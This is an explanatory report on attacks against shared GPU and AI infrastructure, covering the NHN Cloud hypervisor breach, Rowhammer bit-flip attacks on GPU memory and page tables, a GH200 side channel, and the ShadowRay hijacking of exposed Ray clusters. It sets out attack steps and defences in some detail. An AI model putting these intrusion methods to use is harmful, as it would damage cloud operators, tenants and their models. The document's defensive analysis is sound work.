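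How far an intruder can go from one machine depends on the credentials stored there and on the provider's design. Wiz advises providers to assume that a container flaw exists and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers. If each of the eight customers had a separate virtual machine, an escape from a container would normally make the intruder root only in their own. The hypervisor would still protect the other seven. (Attacks on shared GPU memory are a separate danger, since they can damage a neighbour's model without any escape.)

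### The breach at South Korea's National AI Data Center

In the attack on NHN Cloud, malware infected hypervisors themselves. The company runs the National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which opened in October 2023 as part of a government programme to build South Korea's AI industry. Asia Business Daily's *Supporting Industry with Specialized Data Centers Amid AI Semiconductor Shortage* reported in April 2024 that 470 companies had used the centre, including Upstage, a Korean developer of language models. At the time, NHN Cloud owned more than 1,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that around 200 institutions and companies now use the centre, and that NHN Cloud installed newer B300 GPUs there in August 2026.

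NHN Cloud disclosed the breach in a notice to customers on 6 December 2026. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, summarised the notice. The attacker first attempted the breach at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker exploited a vulnerability in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container in the Gwangju data centre. NHN Cloud also found signs that some customers' virtual servers on an affected hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

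That last statement became outdated on 8 December, when the payment company NHN Payco, a customer of NHN Cloud, confirmed that it had lost data on about 5.7 million individual members and 360,000 merchants. The data included names, mobile phone numbers, bank account numbers and some members' resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers). 차 (2026), in the Herald Business article *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*, reports that NHN Cloud traces the leak to the same intrusion, which spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo.

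The table shows how matters stood on 9 December.

| | Confirmed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker used a GPU driver flaw to get into a container | Which flaw and which driver version; what access the attacker already had |
| Hypervisors | Malware infected some of them | How the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors |
| Customers' servers | Some communicated with outside systems | How many did so, and what they sent |
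| Personal data | NHN Payco lost data on about six million members | Whether other customers also lost data |
| Models and training data | Nothing | Whether the attacker copied or changed any |

NHN Cloud discovered the breach on 5 December, six days after the first known attempt on 29 November. The company was still working out when the attacker got in, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer. The attacker could have been inside for more than six days if there was an earlier attempt.

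### Which driver flaw, and how the attacker reached it

Without a CVE number, other operators of NVIDIA GPUs can't tell whether a fix exists for the flaw used against NHN Cloud. On 30 September, NVIDIA published five high-severity flaws in its display driver for Linux and Windows, most of which could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. ThreatRoundup notes that nobody has said whether the attacker used one of them. If so, NHN Cloud had two months to install the fix, and other operators can protect themselves by installing it now, but if the flaw was new, there may be no fix yet.

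According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, NHN Cloud says it has applied patches but has not said which ones. The company has also not linked the breach to the Container Toolkit. An operator who had fixed all three toolkit flaws could still have been vulnerable to this attack.

NHN Cloud's description of the entry also doesn't explain how the attacker reached the driver. A driver normally takes requests only from programs on the same machine, so an attacker usually needs to be running a program there before they can exploit a driver flaw. The attacker could have rented a GPU from NHN Cloud or first broken into a customer's application. NHN Cloud has not said whether either happened.

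### From a container to hypervisors in two cities

KBY Technologies suggests that the driver flaw itself may have let the attacker take over the host from inside the container, but stresses that NHN Cloud has not confirmed this.

A flaw in the GPU driver may also give an attacker control of the hypervisor, depending on where the driver runs. Some providers assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the containers' driver then runs in that machine's own kernel. An attacker who exploits the driver controls the virtual machine but still has to get through the hypervisor. If the containers instead run on the physical machine that also hosts virtual machines, one driver flaw may be enough to reach both the containers and the virtual machines. NHN Cloud has not said which arrangement it used in Gwangju.

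A management tool may have given the attacker another route. Faisal reports that NHN Cloud suspended an operations-management tool in which it had found the compromise, and revoked stolen access credentials. ThreatRoundup says the company disabled the tool's programming interface. Cloud providers use such tools to send commands to many machines at once. An attacker who controlled one might not have needed a flaw in the hypervisor, because the hypervisors would have accepted the tool's commands as legitimate.

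The spread to Pangyo makes this more likely, because a driver flaw on a machine in Gwangju does not by itself give access to a machine in another city. The attacker must have had a connection between the two data centres and either a credential that worked in both or another flaw to exploit in Pangyo. This is an inference from the repairs and the pattern of damage, and NHN Cloud's investigation may find otherwise. If it is correct, the driver flaw gave the attacker initial access, but shared administration caused much of the harm.

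차 also mentions a suggestion that the attacker used ARTEX, an AI-based tool for penetration testing (probing systems for weaknesses). No one has published evidence for this, and the use of ARTEX would not change which boundaries failed.

### Did NHN Cloud spend too little on security?

Korean companies have to disclose what they spend on information security, and 차 uses these figures to suggest that NHN Cloud had allowed its defences to weaken. Between 2023 and 2025, its security staff fell from 38.8 to 37.8 full-time positions. Over the same period, its competitor KT Cloud increased its security staff from 35.4 to 53.1, and Naver Cloud from 86.1 to 102. NHN Cloud's security spending fell from 4.5% of revenue to 3.01%.

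NHN Cloud's security spending rose slightly, from about 6.4 to 6.5 billion won, but fell as a share of revenue because revenue grew from 141.2 billion won to 215.8 billion. Even after the fall, that share was larger than Naver Cloud's (2.61%) or KT Cloud's (1.66%). The staffing figures are stronger evidence than the spending figures, since about the same number of people had to protect a business that had grown by half. They still do not show that a larger team would have stopped this attack.

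### What NHN Cloud's customers can check

Faisal reports that NHN Cloud said the intrusion had exposed the content of services on the affected virtual servers. For an AI company, that content could include weights, training data and users' questions. NHN Cloud's reported statements do not mention models, but this offers customers little reassurance because the Gwangju centre exists to train and run models.

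An intruder who controls a hypervisor can do to its virtual machines what root on a host can do to containers. The hypervisor manages each virtual machine's memory and disks, so the intruder can generally read and alter both from outside. Security software inside the virtual machine may detect nothing, because it can inspect only what the hypervisor presents to it.

NHN Cloud blocked two outside addresses connected with the attack, isolated the machines the attacker had used, replaced credentials and reported the breach to the Korea Internet and Security Agency. It is notifying affected customers individually. It also asked customers to search their network logs from 29 November onward for traffic to the two addresses.

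KBY Technologies points out that a match would justify a closer look but would not prove theft. A customer who finds no match may still have been affected, because the attacker could have used other addresses. If the hypervisor itself is compromised, the attacker could also copy a virtual server's memory or disk and send the copy out directly from the hypervisor, and the customer's own logs would show no unusual traffic.

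Of the two English-language guides, the one from KBY Technologies advises customers to replace passwords and keys only where the logs or NHN Cloud show that the attacker reached a machine. ThreatRoundup's advises treating every key on a virtual server as stolen if the server's logs contain a match. Both tests could miss keys copied through the hypervisor. Until NHN Cloud establishes which hypervisors the malware infected, a customer with valuable models has good reason to replace any key stored on a virtual server in Gwangju or Pangyo, starting with those that give write access to model storage.

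Customers who replace their keys still need to check whether someone has already changed a model, by comparing each stored model file with a copy or hash they kept outside NHN Cloud. Even if the files match, they need to restart their serving programs on clean machines, because the attacker could have altered only the weights in memory.

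## Bit flips in shared GPU memory

Some attackers may be able to change a model's weights in GPU memory without first controlling the host. Between July 2025 and September 2026, academic researchers showed that a program with ordinary user rights can corrupt another program's data on the same GPU. On some machines, it can then take control of the host. Their method, Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. So far these attacks are demonstrations, and the researchers mention no criminal use in their papers.

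### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. To read any part of a row, the chip has to activate the whole row, which drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes every row at regular intervals, which normally restores the charge in time. But if a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

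Drivers and operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which addresses each one may use. This does not prevent Rowhammer, because the attacker's program reads only its own memory and the damage occurs in an adjacent row.

Researchers have known about the problem in computers' main memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They had to overcome two obstacles:

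- **Slow reads.** A GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to read from memory, up to five times as long as an ordinary processor. The researchers made up for this by running many reads in parallel.
- **A defence in the chip.** The memory tracks up to 16 frequently activated rows in each bank (a block of rows) and refreshes their neighbours early. The researchers activated 24 rows in rotation, more than the chip could track, and timed the reads to fit between its refresh commands.

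The tested card issues about 16,000 refresh commands in the 23 milliseconds it takes to refresh all its memory. The program could activate each of the 24 rows once between consecutive refresh commands, which gave every row about 16,000 activations per refresh cycle. The most sensitive cells flipped after 12,300 activations.

### How two tenants come to share a GPU

One tenant can damage another's data this way only if both have data in the same bank. Kubernetes normally assigns a whole GPU to one container, but an administrator can use NVIDIA's GPU Operator to divide a GPU's time between several. Each container then gets the processor for 250 milliseconds at a time by default, long enough for about ten full refresh cycles.

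The containers take turns running on the GPU, but their data can stay in its memory between turns. If the insurer from the earlier example rented a share of such a GPU, its model could be stored next to another customer's data while that customer's program ran.

The attacker also needs one of the model's weights to be stored in a memory cell that flips. In the GPUHammer demonstration, the attacker searched its own memory for such cells, then released the memory containing one just before the victim's program requested some. The software that allocated GPU memory, RAPIDS Memory Manager, reused released memory immediately, so the victim's model was stored in memory that included the weak cell. This setup favoured the attacker, because NVIDIA's standard allocator waits longer before reusing memory. Lin and colleagues did not try the attack with that allocator.

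### What one flip does to a weight

The researchers tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. Some cloud providers also rent out this card. With error correction turned off, the researchers found eight bit flips in four memory banks. They used four of these flips against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights.

A 16-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a number *E*, and ten fraction bits that form a number *F*. Its value is normally

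(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14 and a fraction of 0. The table shows what happens when different bits flip.

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000000 | 2^−1 = 0.5 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11110 (30) | 0000000000 | 2^15 = 32,768 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000001 | About 0.5005 |

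The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight that large can swamp the other numbers in its layer, so that later layers receive meaningless input.

Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit. In the worst case, they reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, one of the five models, from 80.26% to 0.02%, and that of AlexNet, initially the least accurate, from 56.66% to 0.10%. The "up to 80%" in the paper's summary is therefore a fall in percentage points. The models lost over 99% of their original accuracy and did no better than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time on a test with 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

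These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different, randomly chosen weight, but eight attempts were usually enough to ruin a model. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the flips fell on their top exponent bit.

The researchers did not test language models. If a flip had the same effect on the insurer's model, staff would soon notice that the drafts were nonsense and could reload the intact model file from the bucket. GPUHammer therefore let an attacker sabotage a model but not control its answers.

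### From one flipped bit to all of the GPU's memory

Three papers published in 2026 describe attacks that give the attacker much more control. They target the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. The GPU stores these tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can corrupt them too. The attacks differ in detail but follow the same plan:

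1. The attacker finds a weak cell and manipulates the driver into placing one of the attacker's own page tables over it.
2. The attacker flips a bit in that table. One of its entries now leads to a second page table instead of to ordinary data.
3. The attacker edits the second table as if it were data, and can make its entries lead anywhere in the GPU's memory, including to other tenants' models.
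4. Each entry also has a field that marks its address as belonging to the GPU or to the host. By changing this field, the attacker can try to reach the host's memory as well.

Unlike GPUHammer, this method does not require a second tenant. An ordinary user on an unshared machine can use it to become its administrator.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) reached the third step in 17 seconds on average, after searching about three hours for each usable flip. They then copied a language model's weights from a running server. They also recovered secret keys from an encryption program in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

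In another test, the researchers changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of the same five image models fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were still correct, so checking them would not have revealed the cause. An attacker with this much access could make smaller changes that are harder to notice, although the researchers did not demonstrate any.

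*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, which shows that the card in the GPUHammer experiment was not an exception. The team produced more flips by hammering the rows on both sides of the target, and gained read and write access to all of the host's memory in an average of 63 seconds. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reports over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and describes an attack that corrupted the page directory, one level above the page tables.

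### What the IOMMU prevents

Whether the fourth step works depends partly on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. If the IOMMU is off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can read and write all of the host's memory. If it is on, the GPU can reach only the areas its driver has opened to it.

According to the *GeForge* presentation, the attack can access host memory only without the IOMMU. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later study that compares all these attacks, reports that GDDRHammer also ran with the IOMMU disabled. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU enabled.

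The attack exploited mistakes in NVIDIA's kernel driver, which exchanges messages with the GPU through shared memory. The GPU must be able to write to this memory, so the IOMMU allows it. The driver used the length given in a message without checking it. By changing that length, the researchers made the driver write past the end of a buffer into other kernel memory, which they used to become root on the host. They found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them.

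The attack required the kernel's memory addresses, which the researchers assumed an attacker could discover by other means. They recommend that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU and keep page tables away from users' data.

Turning on the IOMMU is still worthwhile because it blocks the simpler route to the host. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes a report that the default BIOS settings leave it disabled, so many machines may not have it on.

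### Error correction and GPUThor

NVIDIA confirmed the GPUHammer findings and recommended that customers turn on error-correcting code (ECC). On the affected cards, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes, or detect but not correct two. The attacks described so far produced isolated flips, so ECC stopped them.

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on an RTX A6000. In *GPUHammer*'s tests, it also reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. ECC is off by default on GDDR6 cards, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented them out with it off. Some providers do not let customers turn it on.

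*GPUThor*, published in September 2026, shows that ECC is not enough to stop these attacks. Most earlier attacks activated the decoy rows as often as the row next to the target. Lin and colleagues found that the chip's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh commands, which let them activate the row next to the target 6.6 times as often as in GPUHammer. On the RTX A6000, this produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in their earlier work. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes.

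The researchers then turned on ECC and hammered four banks of one RTX A6000. This caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that it failed to recognise.

An uncorrectable error makes the GPU stop every program and wait for a reset. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour. If each reset took 18 minutes, the GPU would be out of service for more than a fifth of the time. The driver took about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs, during which the attacker could still use the corrupted page table. With the IOMMU off, that was long enough for the attacker to become root on the host.

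The triple flip was more serious because ECC treated it as a single flip and "corrected" the wrong bit, so the attacker's program kept running. The researchers then used the GPUBreach method to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

| Attack | Cards on which it flipped bits | Host access with IOMMU off | Host access with IOMMU on | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Not attempted | Not attempted | No |
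| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Yes | Not demonstrated | No |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Yes | Not demonstrated | No |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, shown on the A6000 |

ECC still makes the attack much harder. Without it, GPUThor took about a minute from start to finish on the RTX A6000. With it, the researchers needed four days to find suitable flips, and only one flip in four banks worked with the IOMMU on. They also had the machine to themselves, whereas an attacker on a shared GPU would have less control over where data is stored.

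ECC can also help an administrator detect an attack, because the card counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise may mean someone is hammering the memory. However, the researchers found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. After the earlier GPUBreach report, NVIDIA had said only that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice.

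### Why data-centre cards have resisted so far

Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. Lin and colleagues found no flips when they ran GPUHammer on an A100 or GPUThor on an A30, which also uses HBM. The A100's memory has on-die ECC, which corrects single flips inside the chip before they reach any program.

On-die ECC may therefore be hiding flips rather than preventing them. Lin and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including cells that tolerate more activations and a different built-in defence, but could not determine which was responsible. Earlier researchers using special test equipment flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, so HBM is not immune in principle. Several flips close together could also defeat on-die ECC, as they defeated the ECC on the RTX A6000.

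Attacks have also failed to flip bits on some cards without HBM. Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight RTX 6000 cards of the newer Ada generation, and GPUThor produced none on the L4, L40 or RTX 4090. These results may only mean that the attacks are poorly suited to those cards' defences. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's notice suggests that cards from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

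The demonstrated risk is therefore greatest for smaller models on cheaper cards. The insurer's 16-gigabyte model would fit easily on an RTX A6000, while a company serving a much larger model would probably use HBM cards.

### A leak between hardware partitions

Some data-centre GPUs can also be divided in hardware. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each tenant a partition with its own memory channels. Tenants in different partitions do not share memory banks, so one cannot use GPUHammer to corrupt another's weights. (How to choose between such arrangements is a matter for the operator's isolation design.)

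Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that information can still leak between partitions on the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU and lets the GPU use the CPU's memory directly. When a program on the GPU has read the same part of that memory 256 times, the driver moves the data into the GPU's faster memory. All partitions share this driver and the limited number of counters that track the reads.

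A spy in one partition can repeatedly trigger such moves and time them. If another tenant's program is using the counters or keeping the driver busy, the spy's data moves later or not at all. The pattern of delays depends on what the other tenant is running. The researchers used this pattern to identify a tenant's language model with about 90% accuracy and to estimate the length of the text the model was processing to within about five tokens on average.

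Two cooperating programs in different partitions could also use the counters to send each other about 8,500 bits per second. A program with access to secrets but no network connection could leak them this way.

PAGE404 does not flip bits or let a spy read another tenant's prompts or weights. A rival of the insurer might learn which model it uses and roughly how long its customers' letters are, but not their contents. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack does not depend on sharing NVLink. Their results support this, since the spy and the victim were in separate partitions and the leak came from the counters and the driver.

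## Ray clusters hijacked through an open job interface

Since 2023, criminals have been taking over GPU machines by sending their own jobs to Ray clusters whose owners left the job interface open to the internet. This is easier than attacking GPUs with bit flips, which only researchers are known to have done so far.

### What happens when someone submits a job

Ray is open-source software that runs a program across many machines. The company Anyscale maintains it, and its users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs.

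A Ray cluster has one head node, which accepts work, and any number of worker nodes, which often have GPUs. The head node also runs a dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing. Programs can submit work through the same web address, using an interface called the Jobs API:

1. A user sends the head node a web request containing a command that starts a program.
2. Ray runs the command on the cluster.
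3. The program asks Ray for processors and GPUs, and Ray runs parts of it on the nodes that have them. The program can also list all the nodes and ask for a particular one.
4. The program's output and error messages appear in the dashboard.

In its advice on securing Ray, Google Cloud warns that the head node will run arbitrary code for anyone who can send it a request. That code can then schedule work on every other node, so one request can be enough to control the whole cluster.

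Until November 2025, open-source Ray had no login for the dashboard or the Jobs API. Under Ray's security guidelines, operators had to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster, for example with a firewall.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database, marks it as disputed.

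Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) gives the maintainers' position that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. Ray exists to run code that people send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run code on the cluster. Anyscale therefore holds operators responsible for keeping untrusted machines away from the cluster. It also feared that a login would create "the facade of security" and lead users to neglect their networks, but promised to add one as an extra layer of defence.

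Oligo Security based its case on how people install Ray in practice. It found public deployment templates that made the dashboard accept connections on every network interface, and wrote that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting. Industry experts it consulted did not know that the dashboard included a Jobs API. Many security scanners ignore vulnerabilities labeled "disputed", as this one was, and Google's database did not yet contain it, so a company could scan its systems and get no warning that its cluster was open.

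Anyscale was right that a login could not replace a firewall, but it assumed that anyone who could reach the dashboard was entitled to use it, which was the point in dispute. Remote-login programs also exist to run commands, yet they check who is connecting. Anyscale itself had turned on authentication for the Ray clusters it hosted for paying customers. Like the open Ray dashboard, SAP's Tiller server took commands from any program that could reach it.

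*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in software for serving AI models. Developers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide it, so the defaults predictably lead to exposed servers. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. Anyscale sells a hosted version of Ray, and Oligo sells a product that it says can catch attacks scanners miss.

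### The first campaign, September 2023 to March 2024

Oligo disclosed the first attacks on 26 March 2024 and named the campaign ShadowRay. The oldest evidence was a command session that an attacker opened from a Ray cluster on 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE appeared. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

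The attackers mainly installed programs that used the stolen computing time to mine cryptocurrency. They ranked 148th of 3,216 in one mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

The job history on some clusters showed that attackers had also read the file of password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords. Oligo Security found that compromised machines also exposed database passwords and keys for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. Some held Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker overwrite the owner's models there. In one case, the software that managed Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights, which could have let the break-in spread from Ray to the whole Kubernetes cluster.

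Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It quoted AWS prices of up to $858,480 a year for one GPU machine, and about 1,165 machines at that price would cost a billion dollars a year. The estimate therefore describes the price of the hardware, not the victims' losses or the attackers' profits.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, report a second campaign, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers called themselves IronErn440. They needed no new flaw, because Ray's normal features were enough:

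1. They sent test jobs to addresses across the internet. Each job told the server to contact an outside address, so any server that ran the job revealed itself.
2. On those servers, they ran a program that counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and looked for cloud credentials.
3. They listed every working node and used Ray's scheduler to run their software on each one.
4. They installed miners disguised as ordinary system programs. Infected machines downloaded the attackers' latest script every 15 minutes.
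5. They used infected clusters to search for other open Ray dashboards.

The last step made the campaign spread like a worm, and later worms in container clusters also scan for Ray.

The attackers kept their scripts on GitLab until 5 November, when GitLab removed their account after Oligo reported it. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours. Comments in the scripts suggest that they wrote some of the code with a language model.

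To avoid attention, the attackers' program requested 60% of each cluster's processors and GPUs from Ray. Several clusters nevertheless showed 99% processor use, and 60% of one cluster with more than a thousand nodes was running at full load. Renting that cluster would have cost over $3 million a year. The attackers also ran miners that Ray did not track. On one machine, the dashboard showed no GPU activity while programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory.

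Several criminal groups competed for the same clusters. IronErn440's scripts stopped rival miners and some other programs that used more than 25% of a processor, which could include a customer's training job.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers had stolen a database password that gave full control over a company's production database. The evidence that models and datasets were stolen is weaker. On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a network folder with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. They wrote that attackers "could steal" models from compromised machines, but they do not report a confirmed theft of either models or datasets. Wiz's summary of the campaign lists both among the stolen data. A company whose models were on one of these machines should still assume that somebody took them, since the attackers could read the files and send data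 out.

### How many Ray servers were open?

Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. Their charts come from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records the responses. A Shodan search can count servers that respond like a Ray dashboard, but it does not test whether they would run a job submitted by a stranger.

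Some of the 230,000 servers were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge this and say they confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, but they don't say how many they confirmed or how many were honeypots. Decoys can easily inflate such a count because, according to Hammouchi and Lenzini, who build honeypots that imitate AI services, a decoy only has to look from outside like an exposed installation with default settings. The total may also count one cluster several times under different addresses, or include dashboards behind a separate login.

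Oligo's account of the growth is also inconsistent. A chart caption describes a tenfold increase to more than 200,000 servers, which implies about 20,000 in early 2024, but Oligo reports in the text that it saw only a few thousand then.

Independent counts are much lower than Oligo's figure of thousands of servers, although none measures quite the same thing. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), published two days after Oligo's first report, found 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards. Oligo may have counted every machine in a cluster instead of only those with a reachable dashboard, which would explain part of the difference.

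Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses that exposed at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025. That is fewer than Oligo's figure for Ray alone a month later, but Ray may not be one of the 43. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found only 365 Ray Serve pages in April 2025. This count is hard to compare with Oligo's because Ray Serve is the part of Ray that answers requests to models, and many clusters with an open dashboard do not use it.

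The 230,000 figure is best read as a count of responses that looked like Ray. The number of real clusters that would have accepted a stranger's job is unknown and may be far smaller. A researcher could measure it only by running a job on other people's machines. The attackers did this in their first step, so they probably had a more accurate count than any that has been published.

### What stolen GPU time costs a training run

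Suppose a company rents 64 A100 GPUs for a training run that would normally take 30 days. Lumelsky and Elbaz give a price of $3 to $4 an hour for an A100. At $3.50, the run costs about $161,000. The calculation below rests on three further assumptions:

- The GPUs work in lockstep. At each step they all process some data, exchange results and wait for the slowest before continuing.
- GPU computing takes up all of the step, so the time for loading data and exchanging results is negligible.
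- A miner takes a constant share *m* of every GPU's computing time, and the training program does not crash.

The training program then has only 1 − *m* of each GPU, and the run takes

new duration = normal duration / (1 − *m*)

| Share taken by the miner | A step that normally takes 10 seconds | Length of the run | Extra rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 seconds | 33.3 days | $18,000 |
| 30% | 14.3 seconds | 42.9 days | $69,000 |
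| 60% | 25 seconds | 75 days | $242,000 |

With 60% of its GPU time lost, the company would finish 45 days late and pay two and a half times the planned amount. If it had reserved the GPUs for exactly 30 days, it would have completed only 40% of the training by the end of the reservation.

A miner on only some of the machines can cause the same delay. If it takes 60% of the capacity of each of eight GPUs, the other 56 still wait for those eight at every step, and the run again takes 75 days. The attacker gains the equivalent of 4.8 GPUs while the company loses 38.4.

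Early detection saves most of the money. If the company removes the miner after a week, it has lost 60% of seven days, or 4.2 days of cluster time, which costs about $22,600 in rent. An engineer who records the time per step would see it jump from 10 to 25 seconds. Limiting the miner to 60% therefore hides it poorly on a busy training cluster and better on a partly idle one.

Real losses could be smaller or larger than these. A miner that uses only CPUs may barely slow the GPUs, as long as enough CPU time remains to prepare the training data. A company that owns its machines pays for extra electricity instead of rent, though its work is still delayed. But some clusters automatically rent more machines when jobs are waiting, so a miner's requests could add directly to the bill. If the attacker's scripts stop the training program, the company also loses all work since the last checkpoint. With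 hourly checkpoints, that is half an hour on average, or $112 for 64 GPUs. Stopping the program more than once an hour could prevent the run from making any progress.

### Did the attackers alter a model?

Nobody has publicly shown that either campaign altered a model. Oligo Security warned that attackers could have infected models during training, reduced their accuracy, or changed customers' requests and the answers to them. These warnings are technically sound, but neither Oligo nor Lumelsky and Elbaz identified an altered model.

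The attackers' behaviour suggests that they mainly wanted money, which they could make by mining cryptocurrency without changing the victim's model. Tampering is therefore less likely but still possible, especially since several groups used the same clusters. A victim can compare finished model files with trusted copies, but a model that was still in training during the break-in has no clean version to compare against. The safest course is to return to a checkpoint from before the intrusion, check the data and retrain from there, which adds to the cost of the stolen computing time.

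### What Ray has changed

Anyscale first responded to the attacks in March 2024 by releasing a tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. Anyscale warned that a cluster could pass the test and still be exposed, because a company's firewall might forward traffic in ways the tool could not detect.

Anyscale had promised a login in November 2023 and added it two years later. Saglam (2025) announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its report on ShadowRay 2.0. The nodes and users of a cluster share one secret token, and Ray rejects requests that do not include it. An outsider can still reach an exposed dashboard but cannot submit a job without the token.

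Saglam described the feature as "opt-out", but version 2.52.0 shipped with it turned off. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, issued an advisory about that default and rated it 9.3 out of 10.

Version 2.52.0 also fixed another flaw, which weakens the argument that a trusted network is enough protection. Developers often run Ray on their laptops, where the dashboard accepts connections only from the same machine. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could still reach the dashboard through the developer's browser. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking their User-Agent header, but in Firefox and Safari a page could change that header. The page then used DNS rebinding, which points the attacker's domain name at the local machine, to make the browser treat the attacker's site and the dashboard as the same site. It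 could then run commands on the laptop. An office firewall would not have stopped this attack, because the request came from the developer's own machine.

CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it. Token authentication also blocks the attack, because the web page cannot read the token, but in August 2026 operators still had to turn it on themselves.

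Whether token authentication is on by default now depends on the version, according to Ray's documentation.

| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| From 2.52.0 | Available but off by default |
| From 2.59 | On by default for a cluster that a program starts on its own machine; a head node that an operator starts by hand uses it only if a token already exists, and otherwise starts unprotected with a warning |
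| From 2.61 | On by default for every cluster, including those with many machines |

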